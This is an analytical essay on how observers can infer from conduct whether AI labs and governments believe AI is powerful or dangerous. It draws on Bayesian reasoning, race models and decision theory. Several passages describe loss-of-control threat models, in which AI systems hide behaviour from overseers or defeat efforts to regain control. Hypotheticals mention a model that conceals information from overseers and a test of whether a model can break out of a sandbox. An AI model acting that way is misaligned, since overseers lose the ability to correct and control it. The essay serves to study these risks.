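# What Conduct Shows About Belief in AI's Power and Belief in AI's Danger

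## Two beliefs about AI, and why people look to conduct for them

In the 2020s, artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of state policy and attracted very large private investment. A handful of companies known as frontier laboratories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models. AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres, chiefly for compute, the hardware and time needed to train and run a model. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and armed forces have begun to use AI. Meanwhile, several leaders of the frontier laboratories have warned that the technology could end human civilisation.

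Observers often try to infer from this activity what governments and laboratories really think about AI. They may be asking about either of two beliefs. Belief in power is the belief that AI will transform economic output, military strength or both. Belief in danger is the belief that advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing a civilisation-scale catastrophe, such as human extinction or a collapse with no recovery in sight. There is no agreed threshold for a substantial chance, but the most common figure is 10%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many experts put the chance of extinction at about that level. Someone who agrees with those experts believes in danger, even though they think the catastrophe will probably not happen.

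The catastrophe could happen in two ways. In the first, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls loss of control, AI systems act outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either impossible or extremely costly. In the second, the AI does exactly what its user wants, and the user is a criminal, a terrorist group or a hostile government. Journalists divide doomsday scenarios the same way, as in ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

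Danger from loss of control threatens the builder of an AI system as much as anyone else, while danger from misuse or rivals gives a government or company that trusts itself a reason to build first. In a 2024 interview excerpted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, described lying awake over "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI" and put deception by AI systems among longer-term, theoretical risks. A person with those fears can build as fast as possible without contradicting them.

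### Whether danger implies power

Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for loss of control. AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. The capabilities required include hiding behaviour from overseers, carrying out long plans in complex environments and defeating attempts to regain control. A system that could do all this against the resistance of states would be very valuable to an army or a company. So anyone who expects a catastrophe through loss of control also expects powerful AI. But a person can expect AI to double output or decide wars and still think it will do as it is told.

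A loss-of-control catastrophe cannot be more likely than powerful AI itself. Someone who gives powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving, and catastrophe a 20% chance if it does, gives catastrophe a 10% chance overall. A person could also hold the odd position that powerful AI has only a 12% chance of arriving but would almost certainly cause disaster if it did. They would believe in the danger while thinking the power will probably never arrive. Nobody who runs a frontier laboratory seems to reason like this. A more common view is that catastrophe might strike before anyone enjoys the economic gains. People with this view do believe in AI's power, because they think AI will be capable of transforming the economy.

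The implication is weaker for misuse, because a specialised model could help someone design a pathogen that kills huge numbers of people without otherwise affecting economic output. It holds almost by definition for rivals, since a rival's AI is frightening to the extent that it adds to the rival's strength.

A harder case is a disaster that a weak system causes because people trust it too much. Suppose a government connects a mediocre AI system to its missile-warning network. Officers get used to relying on it, it reports an attack that is not happening, and the government launches its own missiles. The result is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, even though the AI was never powerful. Such over-reliance is plausible. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI help. Participants corrected the AI's mistakes less often when correcting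 took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably.

Whether this case breaks the implication depends on what "loss of control" means, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the term has no common, clear definition. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The officers never lost that ability, since they could have switched the system off at any moment but saw no reason to. Bengio and colleagues would likewise put the case nearer to what they call passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives a broader account, in which enough disruption can make humans lose control without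 any AI gaining it. On that account, a weak system might be enough to cause loss of control, so danger does not imply power.

The narrower reading suits the question of what actors believe about AI. In the missile case, the destructive force comes from the missiles, and someone who fears such an accident would fear a faulty radar for much the same reason. Still, the position is coherent. Someone who holds it would want to keep AI out of critical systems and would care little about who leads in building it.

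### Three kinds of actor

Leaving that position aside, three kinds of actor remain. A sceptic believes in neither power nor danger and regards AI as ordinary software, possibly overpriced. A power-only actor expects AI to transform the economy or warfare and thinks the chance of catastrophe is negligible. A power-and-danger actor expects the same transformation and sees a substantial chance that it ends in catastrophe. An actor who believes only in AI's power and fears losing to a competitor still counts as power-only, unless they think losing would be a catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation.

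There is some survey evidence that power-only actors exist. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters. One cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. These experts tended to think that people can just switch off a badly behaved system and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also tended to want artificial general intelligence (defined in the survey as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists) sooner. The other cluster saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and favoured caution. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, so the survey is a poor guide to how common each view is, but it does show that people who know the technology can be enthusiastic about very capable AI without fearing it.

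### Believing, caring and holding back

Belief in danger is a belief about how probable a catastrophe is, which is separate from how much a person cares about it. Someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and accept the risk because they value the benefits highly, or because they think little about events after their own death. People can also believe that a risk deserves concern and that it is overstated. Field reports that 77% of the experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both.

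People also disagree about whether anyone can reduce the danger. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. Someone who agrees has a reason to fund safety research, but a fatalist who thinks the risk is just as high does not, and may look from the outside like someone who sees no danger.

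Conduct also depends on whether people think their own restraint would help. Imagine a laboratory head who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if every company carries on. If her company alone stopped, she thinks, competitors would hire its staff and win its customers, and the chance would fall only to 19.5%. It might rise to 21% if hers is the most careful company in the field. She can sincerely believe in the danger, care about it a great deal and still keep building. Scher and colleagues call the laboratories' predicament a collective action problem. They report that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has indicated that he takes part because the race would go on without him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei similarly wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers.

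The same essay shows how such a judgement can shift. Amodei thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them with the extra time. By September 2026 he favoured slowing down. He had grown more worried, but he had also changed his estimate of what a delay would achieve.

### What laboratory heads and governments have said

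In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Sam Altman of OpenAI has been less consistent. The Future of Life Institute quotes him saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", warning in 2023 of "lights out for all of us", and predicting in 2025 that the transition would feel "impressive but manageable". Yet in November 2025 his company still described the risks of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as potentially catastrophic.

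The United States government has spoken differently. On 10 September 2026, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied, and said he worried about failing to "win AI", according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*. Days later he called such fears a hoax, according to Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026). Taken at face value, these statements make him a power-only actor, one who believes in AI's power but not its danger.

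There are several reasons not to take anyone simply at their word. Estimates of the danger are vague. Axios points out that inside a laboratory a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for great uncertainty, and Amodei's "really, really badly" need not mean extinction. Speakers also adjust to their audience and to the times. Altman urged senators in 2023 to license AI developers, but in 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership. Finally, speakers have interests. Some people think the laboratories' warnings are partly marketing, and a president who wants nothing to slow the industry has an equally clear motive to deny the danger.

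Many people look to conduct, though, because what is said about AI often doesn't match what is done. Thompson (2026) observes in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that the builders publish essays and open letters about slowing down, then mostly go back to building more powerful AI. Trump's government shows a smaller mismatch. Within two weeks of the "hoax" remark, it had agreed with China to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But a channel takes little effort to set up, and a government might want one for incidents far short of catastrophe.

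### Why states need to know what other states believe

A government weighing an agreement to limit AI has to guess whether the other side would keep it. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the key question is whether a defector's better chance of winning outweighs the added risk of catastrophe. The answer depends on how the potential defector sees that risk.

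Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put this into a model. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that its system escapes control, which costs both states C. Take two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1), with little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires (σ = 0.1 in the model). With s = 0.85 for the chance that a racing winner stays safe, and B = (1 − s)/σ = 1.5 for the advantage that racing gives, their formulas yield two thresholds:

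- A state pauses, provided its rival pauses too, if C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × 0.5 − 1, which is about 1.6.
- A state pauses even if its rival races if C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × 0.5 − 1, which is about 8.9.

A state that rates the harm of losing control at 3, three times the value of a safe win, will pause if it expects its rival to pause and race if it expects its rival to race. If the rival rates the harm at 1, the rival will race whatever the first state does, and the worried state does best to race too. The worried state's conduct then looks exactly like that of a state with no fear of losing control. If both rate the harm at 3, a mutual pause is stable, but only if each knows enough about the other to expect it to pause.

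The two kinds of danger need separate treatment because they push states in opposite directions in the model. Fear of a rival's victory enters through W, and a larger W pushes states towards racing by raising both thresholds. Lowering W to 0.7 reduces the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. Fear of lost control enters through C and pushes states towards a pause. Roussel and colleagues treat C as objective and the same for both states, and leave differing beliefs about it to future work, although those differences are most of the problem for a government deciding whether to trust another.

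Treaty proposals sometimes assume that states believe AI is dangerous. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that signatories regard the risk from AI as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s, partly because states willing to negotiate limits would probably share this conviction. That reasoning goes from conduct to belief, and it is shaky. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt because they fear AI takeover, note that others might support one without that fear, since it would also guard against mass unemployment and geopolitical upheaval. A state that signed for those reasons might leave once they no longer applied. Shared danger does not guarantee cooperation either. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), said that the United States and China both have an interest in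 avoiding catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

### Revealed preference

Economists have long inferred what people think and want from what they choose. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without any reference to mental states. On this view, preferring an apple to a pear just means choosing the apple when both are on offer. The idea of revealed preference grew out of this proposal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists have not gone as far as Samuelson. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the view that preferences and beliefs are real states and that behaviour is evidence of them, much as measurements are evidence of electrons.

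A revealed belief, by analogy, is a belief that observers attribute to someone because of what they do. It is harder to infer than a preference between fruits, because a choice depends on both beliefs and desires. The philosopher Francesco Guala describes even preferences as dispositions that depend on belief. A man who leaves home without an umbrella may expect a dry day, may not mind getting wet, or may own an umbrella too poor to keep him dry. His choice favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first than under the second, which statisticians express as a likelihood ratio. Similarly, the leaders of a laboratory that keeps building AI may see no danger, may accept the danger, or may think that stopping would not help.

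## When a piece of conduct can tell the two beliefs apart

Bayes' rule, a theorem named after the British cleric Thomas Bayes, gives the amount by which a likelihood ratio should change an observer's mind. It is easiest to use with odds. If an observer thinks a company is twice as likely to be power-only as power-and-danger, the odds of power-and-danger against power-only are 1 to 2. When the company does something, the observer multiplies:

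odds after = odds before × (probability of the conduct from an actor who believes in both ÷ probability of the conduct from an actor who believes in power alone)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 6 turns odds of 1 to 2 into 3 to 1. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the conduct is no evidence about belief in danger, however dramatic it looks.

The general form of the rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) works for any two hypotheses, so an observer can compare actors who believe in danger with power-only actors and leave out the sceptics. Many presentations of the rule instead compare a hypothesis with its negation, which here would group sceptics with power-only actors even though the two behave very differently.

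A company that spends $100 billion on data centres gives good evidence that it believes in AI's power, because a sceptic would find the bill absurd. The spending doesn't show whether the company also believes in AI's danger, because companies with and without that belief face the same bill and hope for the same revenue. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender suffers a loss if it fails to follow through. Such a signal can separate the two beliefs only if the possible loss puts off one kind of actor much more than the other.

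Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, made a similar point to CIA analysts. In his chapter on Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, he says that a high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness. His main example, with made-up evidence, is whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. He gives no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statement, because Saddam might say the same thing whatever he planned. He does count longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents, because they are more likely if Iraq is preparing to retaliate.

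### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An observer who knows little about a company starts with a probability of 0.5 that it believes in neither AI's power nor its danger, 0.3 that it believes in the power alone, and 0.2 that it believes in both. The company then invests heavily in AI, and later finishes a product and withholds it from sale.

| | Neither | Power alone | Both |
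|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Chance that such a company invests heavily | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Probability after the investment | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Chance that such an investor withholds the product | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Probability after the withholding | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.76 |

The third row is calculated by multiplying each starting probability by the chance below it, which gives 0.05, 0.24 and 0.14, and then dividing each result by their total, 0.43. The new probabilities add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding.

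The investment raises the probability that the company believes in danger from 0.20 to 0.33. But among the cases in which the company believes in power, the share in which it also believes in danger falls from 0.40 to 0.37.

Both changes are correct. Heavy investment is seven or eight times as probable from a believer in power as from a sceptic, so it nearly rules out the sceptic, whose probability drops by 0.38. The other two types gain that 0.38 between them. Believers in danger gain because they also believe in power. The likelihood ratio between them and those who believe only in power is 0.7 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.88, which is slightly below 1 because the example assumes that fear makes a few companies hold back.

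If the observer had compared believers in danger with everyone else, the ratio would have been about 1.9, and the investment would have looked like modest evidence of fear. That ratio is right for a company the observer knows nothing about. But hardly anyone doubts that the frontier laboratories believe in AI's power, so for them the relevant change is the small fall from 0.40 to 0.37.

Withholding a product, by contrast, does help tell the two beliefs apart. The probabilities of withholding are for a company that has already invested heavily, since a company without a product has nothing to withhold. In the example, most companies that believe in AI's danger release the product anyway. But they are six times as likely to withhold it as companies that believe only in AI's power, so withholding raises the probability that a company holds both beliefs from 0.33 to 0.76.

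This result depends heavily on the assumption that power-only companies withhold a product with probability 0.05. Heuer advises analysts to recheck the few items that most affect a conclusion and ask what happens if they are wrong. If power-only companies often have commercial reasons to withhold a product, and do so with probability 0.15, the final probability of "both" is only 0.53. If they withhold as often as the fearful companies do, it is 0.37, and nearly all of the rise from 0.33 again comes from ruling out sceptics.

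Doctors can estimate the likelihoods for a medical test by counting how many sick and healthy patients test positive. People who disagree about whether a patient is ill can then still agree on how strong the evidence is, an advantage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses. Nobody can do this for AI laboratories, because there are only a handful of them and no independent test reveals which ones believe AI is dangerous. The likelihoods are therefore judgements, and it is sensible to try several values.

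The starting share of 0.40 has a little more support. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. But executives and ministers may think quite differently from these researchers.

### Conduct that the situation explains

Observers tend to read too much into what people do under pressure. In *The Correspondence Bias*, Gilbert and Malone (1995) compare this to watching a balloon rise on a windy day. The balloon may contain helium, but the wind alone might have lifted it. Likewise, if a person's situation already explains what they did, observers shouldn't attribute it to the person's character or convictions.

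People often break the rule. In a 1967 study by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Some participants learned that a debate coach had told the writer which side to take. They still tended to think the writer believed the essay, although less strongly than participants who thought the writer had chosen freely.

Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) question the usual view that such inferences are errors. The likelihood ratio shows how the participants could be partly right. Suppose every student who likes Castro writes the pro-Castro essay when told to, while one in ten of those who dislike him refuses. The essay is then weak evidence that its writer likes Castro, with a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. The ratio is exactly 1 only if both groups are equally likely to comply.

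Competition between laboratories or states can have the same effect as the coach's instruction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) presents a model in which a catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally. The size of the catastrophe therefore doesn't affect the choice between leading and following, and racing is consistent with either belief. An observer who wants to know what a racing company believes should look at what it does when the competitive pressure changes.

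Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, gives similar advice about animals. An animal that screams may be trying to make its companions climb trees, or to make them think there is a leopard nearby. To find out which, Bennett recommends looking for, or trying to provoke, further behaviour that fits only one of the explanations. Researchers cannot easily experiment on a frontier laboratory, but they can sometimes observe how it responds when its circumstances change. If its closest competitor has a serious setback, a laboratory that believes only in AI's power will probably press its advantage. One that was racing reluctantly might use the time to slow down.

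### Four marks of discriminating conduct

Discriminating conduct needs a high likelihood ratio, so power-only actors must rarely engage in it. They will rarely do so if it works against their aims and they have no other reason for it. Power-only actors want power and profit, so they avoid giving them up. They like limits on their rivals but dislike limits on themselves. They expect AI to obey its owner, so they care a lot about who the owner is. And they have no use for a precaution against a catastrophe that they do not expect. This suggests four marks:

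- The conduct gives up power or profit.
- It binds the actor as well as its rivals.
- It targets how the system behaves, and not only who owns it.
- It would be pointless if the system were safe.

Each of them can mislead when taken alone.

Companies give up profit for many reasons unrelated to catastrophe. A laboratory might sell access to its model at a loss to take customers from a competitor. It might cancel a voice-cloning product because lawsuits from fraud victims would cost more than the product earns. In both cases it gives up revenue now in the hope of having more money later. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a loss is a sacrifice or an investment. CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments. For example, an official may see a delayed release as a great sacrifice, while the company thinks it is giving up little to keep its best model for its own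 engineers.

A limit that applies to everyone may restrict some actors more than others. Suppose a state two years behind its rival proposes a cap on the compute either of them may use to train a model. The cap applies to both, but the weaker state doesn't have enough chips to reach it, so only the rival gives anything up. A state that believes in AI's power but not its danger would welcome such a treaty. Similarly, a large company might support a licensing law with fees that it can easily afford but its smaller competitors can't. A limit counts as binding on an actor only if the actor would probably have exceeded it otherwise.

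Companies often have commercial reasons to improve an AI system's behaviour, since few people will pay for a model that deletes their files. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in safety for many types of accident, but that they neglect the forward-looking research needed for catastrophic tail risks (improbable, extremely harmful outcomes). Armies also have ordinary reasons to want weapons that hit only the intended target. Work on an AI system's behaviour is better evidence of belief in danger when it addresses failures that customers and commanders have not yet encountered and would not pay to prevent.

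The same mark can also miss real belief in danger. A government that fears a terrorist will use AI to design a pathogen has good reason to control who gets the model, but may not care much how the model behaves when its own scientists use it. Though it may fear a civilisation-scale catastrophe, its conduct could look the same as that of a government that believes only in AI's power and wants to keep a valuable technology to itself. Conduct aimed at the model's behaviour is therefore mainly useful for detecting fear of losing control. Fear of misuse or rivals is harder to separate from ordinary secrecy and competition.

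The requirement that the conduct be pointless if the system were safe separates the two beliefs only if "safe" means "free of catastrophic danger." Suppose a company pays engineers to check whether its model can break out of a test environment. The check would be pointless if the model could never do any harm. But a company that believes only in AI's power might also pay for it, because a model that broke into another company's computers would be expensive and embarrassing.

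Even then, an actor may do something pointless for show. A company could publish a two-page plan for shutting down a rogue superintelligence. The plan has no practical use if superintelligence cannot go rogue, but it takes an afternoon to write and may please regulators and worried employees.

The marks are more useful together because they rule out different explanations. Suppose a laboratory's tests show that its most profitable model hides information from its overseers. The laboratory takes the model off the market for a year and stops using it internally, although no law requires this and its competitors keep selling theirs. It can't be doing this to keep a better tool for its own staff or to hold back competitors. A laboratory that believed only in AI's power might still do it if it feared losing customers once they heard about the deception, but that should be uncommon, especially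 if customers have shown no sign of caring.

### When the expected conduct is missing

If withholding a product is evidence that a company believes in AI's danger, releasing it must be evidence against that belief, though not necessarily equally strong evidence. In the worked example, companies that believe in both AI's power and its danger release the product with probability 0.70, and companies that believe only in its power do so with probability 0.95. The likelihood ratio for a release is 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74. A release lowers the probability that the company holds both beliefs from 0.33 to 0.26, a much smaller change than the rise to 0.76 when the company withholds the product.

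The fact that a company did not do something is strong evidence only if one of the hypotheses made doing it very likely. If 90% of companies that believed in danger withheld such products, a release would have a ratio of about 0.11 and would come close to ruling that belief out. Heuer recalls the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's failure to bark is the vital clue, because dogs usually bark at strangers.

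Heuer also asks analysts to consider why they are not seeing something they expected. It may not have happened, outsiders may not normally be able to observe it, someone may be hiding it, or nobody may have looked. All of these are possible with AI. For example, a company may decide not to release a model that the public has never heard of. Suppose outsiders learn of only half of all withheld products, whatever the company's reasons. A withholding they learn about still has a ratio of 6, because secrecy halves both probabilities. But the ratio for seeing nothing moves from 0.74 to about 0.87, which is close to no evidence.

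The largest uncertainty is how often people who believe AI is dangerous would show restraint, since they may think that stopping alone would not help. According to testimony to the Canadian parliament published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger thinks most laboratory heads are in this position. If he is right, their failure to stop is poor evidence that they are not frightened. Some may even speed up, because an actor that thinks its rivals are less careful has an extra reason to deploy first. Tan calls this extra reason the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the catastrophe the actor fears.

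*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that each side does best to race whatever the other does. It argues that racing increases risks, makes opponents more likely to race and may bring smaller benefits than supporters of racing expect. If the leaders of laboratories and states accepted this argument, those who believed AI was dangerous would hold back more often, and racing would be better evidence against that belief. Even if the argument is correct, it changes what racing shows only if leaders accept it, because a government that mistakenly thinks it has to race will do so even if it is terrified of AI.

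It therefore helps to ask what the actor would have given up by holding back, and what the actor thought holding back would achieve. Someone who believes AI is dangerous may keep building it because they doubt that a halt would help. That doubt does not explain why they would refuse an easy precaution that works without anyone else's cooperation, such as testing a new model for dangerous abilities before giving it access to the company's computers. Ignorance or carelessness could still be the reason, but the race with other developers would be a much weaker excuse.

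### Evidence that comes in clusters

Observers usually have more than one piece of conduct to go on. Multiplying the pieces' separate likelihood ratios together is correct only if the pieces are independent once we know what the actor believes. Otherwise, the ratio for the second piece has to compare how probable that piece is from each kind of actor, given that the first has already happened.

Suppose the company in the worked example withholds a second product. This may add little evidence, because the company may have a policy of withholding such products. Whether it withheld the first out of fear of catastrophe or fear of lawsuits, it will probably withhold the second for the same reason. If the chance of a second withholding is 0.9 in either case, the second decision has a ratio of 1, and the probability of "both" stays at 0.76. Treating the two decisions as independent would instead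 give a combined ratio of 6 × 6 = 36 and raise the probability to about 0.95.

A lack of restraint can also look like more evidence than it is. When a laboratory releases ten models in a row, the releases are not ten independent signs that it sees no danger. Its leaders may think that holding back is futile, and that one opinion would explain all ten.

The actions of different actors can also share a cause. Five companies may announce data centres within a few months because each is afraid of falling behind the others, and several allied governments may adopt the same policy because the largest of them asked for it. Observers who count each of these actions as separate evidence will become far too confident. Heuer notes that it is easy to list a lot of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, and that analysts often find their judgements rest on very few items.

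Varied conduct helps distinguish the two beliefs, but only if the different pieces of conduct have different alternative explanations. Bennett argues that we have better grounds for attributing a belief to an animal when its behaviour varies with the circumstances and no simpler explanation accounts for all of it. Suppose a laboratory withholds a profitable model, supports a law that would cost it more than its competitors, and pays outsiders to look for hidden flaws in its systems. Fear of lawsuits might explain the first, a wish to please politicians the second, and a wish to reassure customers the third. A laboratory that believed only in AI's power would need several motives to do all three, while belief in AI's danger would be enough to explain them all.

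However, a single ordinary motive, such as wanting a reputation for caution, may also explain everything. CSET advises leaders to embed their signals in coherent strategies and notes that several compatible signals can make a commitment more credible. When a company follows this advice, an observer may be looking at several products of one plan. A company that built its brand on caution would have a reason to do all three things whether or not it expected a catastrophe, so more acts that fit the brand would add little evidence of what it expected. Conduct that damaged the brand, such as publishing an embarrassing failure that nobody else could have discovered, would be more informative.

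## Why choices do not fix the probability someone gives to catastrophe

Conduct that distinguishes belief in AI's danger from belief in its power can show that a laboratory's leaders take catastrophe seriously, but not how likely they think it is. They might withhold a profitable model over a 40% chance of disaster or a 3% chance, and 3% is well below the usual 10% figure for belief in danger.

Economists infer the probability a person gives to an event from the bets that person will accept, a standard method that goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. If a woman will pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it rains tomorrow, she presumably thinks rain is 20% likely. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that people whose choices obey certain rules act as if they gave every event a probability and every payoff a utility, or worth,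 and then chose the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities.

Inferring the probability someone gives to an event from their choices works well for rain but badly for catastrophe, because a catastrophe would change what money is worth. The people whose beliefs matter most can also make a catastrophe more or less likely, and many of them decide as members of a board or a government.

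### When the event changes what money is worth

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines an outsider who wants to forecast an election in a remote country and consults a local expert. The expert believes that one candidate will win, but she also thinks his victory would be an irreversible disaster, after which she wouldn't care about money. So she will pay nothing for a ticket that returns a dollar if he wins. An outsider who judges her beliefs by her bets will wrongly conclude that she thinks he has no chance of winning.

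Her case involves state-dependent utility, in which the worth of a payoff depends on which event happens. The best-known example is Mr Smith, whom the economist Robert Aumann described to Savage in a letter later published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann 1987). Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so his wife would like to know what he thinks of her chances. A decision theorist tries to find out by offering him bets on the outcome.

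Baccelli considers several ways Mr Smith might react to his wife's death. Suppose he thinks the operation is equally likely to succeed or fail. If her death would leave him so devastated that money meant nothing to him, he would bet like the election expert, and the theorist would conclude that he was sure of success. If he would carry on but enjoy everything half as much, a dollar after a failure would be worth 50 cents to him. He would then bet as if success were twice as likely as failure, and the theorist would conclude that he gave success a probability of two thirds.

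The theorist could detect some reactions from a person's bets. Suppose Mr Smith would become more cautious as a widower, so that the worth of money to him after a failure would be the square root of the sum. He gives a 10% chance to the operation succeeding within an hour, and 50% to it failing. With a prize of $100, he would rather bet on the quick success, which is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him, than on the failure, which is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. With a prize of $9, he would rather bet on the failure, because the quick success is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and the failure is worth 0.5 × √9 = 1.5. The theorist would see that the size of the prize changes which event Mr Smith seems to think likelier, and would know that something was wrong. But the devastated husband and the one who enjoys life half as much obey all of Savage's rules, so the theorist would see nothing wrong in their bets.

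*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives a short proof that the same choices always fit more than one set of probabilities. Expected utility multiplies the probability of each event by the worth of what the person gets if it happens. If an observer doubles the probability of an event and halves the worth of everything the person could get in it, the product stays the same. The observer can make offsetting changes like this to every event, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1, and the new beliefs and values will lead to exactly the same choices. For example, a man may be indifferent between winning $10 if a bill passes and winning $10 if it fails. He may think the chances are even and value the money equally either way, or he may think the bill has a one-in-three chance of passing and that money would be worth twice as much to him if it passed.

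Savage got a single set of probabilities by assuming that money is worth the same whatever happens. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls this a tacit convention that does not follow from the rules of choice.

### A ticket that pays after a catastrophe

Suppose a woman believes that an AI catastrophe is 20% likely. She expects that some people, including her, would survive it, but that an extra dollar would then be worth only a hundredth of what it would be worth otherwise. Someone offers her a ticket that returns a dollar if the catastrophe happens. If she pays a price x, in dollars, she loses x if there is no catastrophe and gains 1 − x if there is one. The highest price she will pay makes the expected gain equal to the expected loss:

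0.2 × 0.01 × (1 − x) = 0.8 × x

The solution is a price of about $0.0025. An observer who treats this price as her probability will conclude that she gives the catastrophe a 0.25% chance, which is 80 times too low. The observer would think she nearly rules out the danger when she actually believes in it.

Other people would pay the same price for different reasons:

| Chance the person gives to catastrophe | Worth of a dollar after it, compared with a dollar otherwise |
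|---|---|
| 0.25% | The same |
| 2.4% | A tenth |
| 20% | A hundredth |
| 71% | A thousandth |

The price someone will pay can also overstate the probability he gives to catastrophe. Someone who imagines a collapse in which cash buys scarce food might value a dollar five times as much after it. If he thinks the collapse is 5% likely, he will pay about 21 cents for the ticket, and anyone who reads that price as his probability will overestimate it about fourfold.

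A bet that pays out on human extinction is worthless even to someone who is certain that extinction is coming, because nobody would be alive to collect. The same problem affects any choice whose payoff depends on civilisation surviving, including investment in data centres. In general, as Baccelli shows, if a person cares what they receive when an event happens, we can safely conclude from their bets only that they give the event some chance above zero. We cannot even tell from bets alone which of two events they think is more likely.

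### Ways around the problem

Savage answered Aumann by describing the payoffs more fully. Mr Smith wins either "$50 and the operation has failed" or "$50 and the operation has succeeded", and he can value these differently. However, Savage's method requires people to rank options that give the same payoff whatever happens. One of these would now give Mr Smith "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails, which is impossible. Savage seems to have known that his answer was incomplete. According to *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023), he told Aumann that the problem was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

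Another response is to stop trying to identify beliefs and use only the product of probability and worth, which is enough to predict much of what people do. This is reasonable for some purposes, such as when a government wants to know whether a rival will keep to a pause in AI development. The government mainly needs to predict the rival's conduct, so it may not matter much whether the rival thinks a moderate harm is likely or a terrible harm is unlikely. But a legislator who wants to learn from a laboratory how dangerous AI is needs the probability itself, because she will combine it with her own view of how bad a catastrophe would be. Mrs Smith likewise wants to know her husband's medical opinion, and knowing how much he would enjoy money as a widower does not help her.

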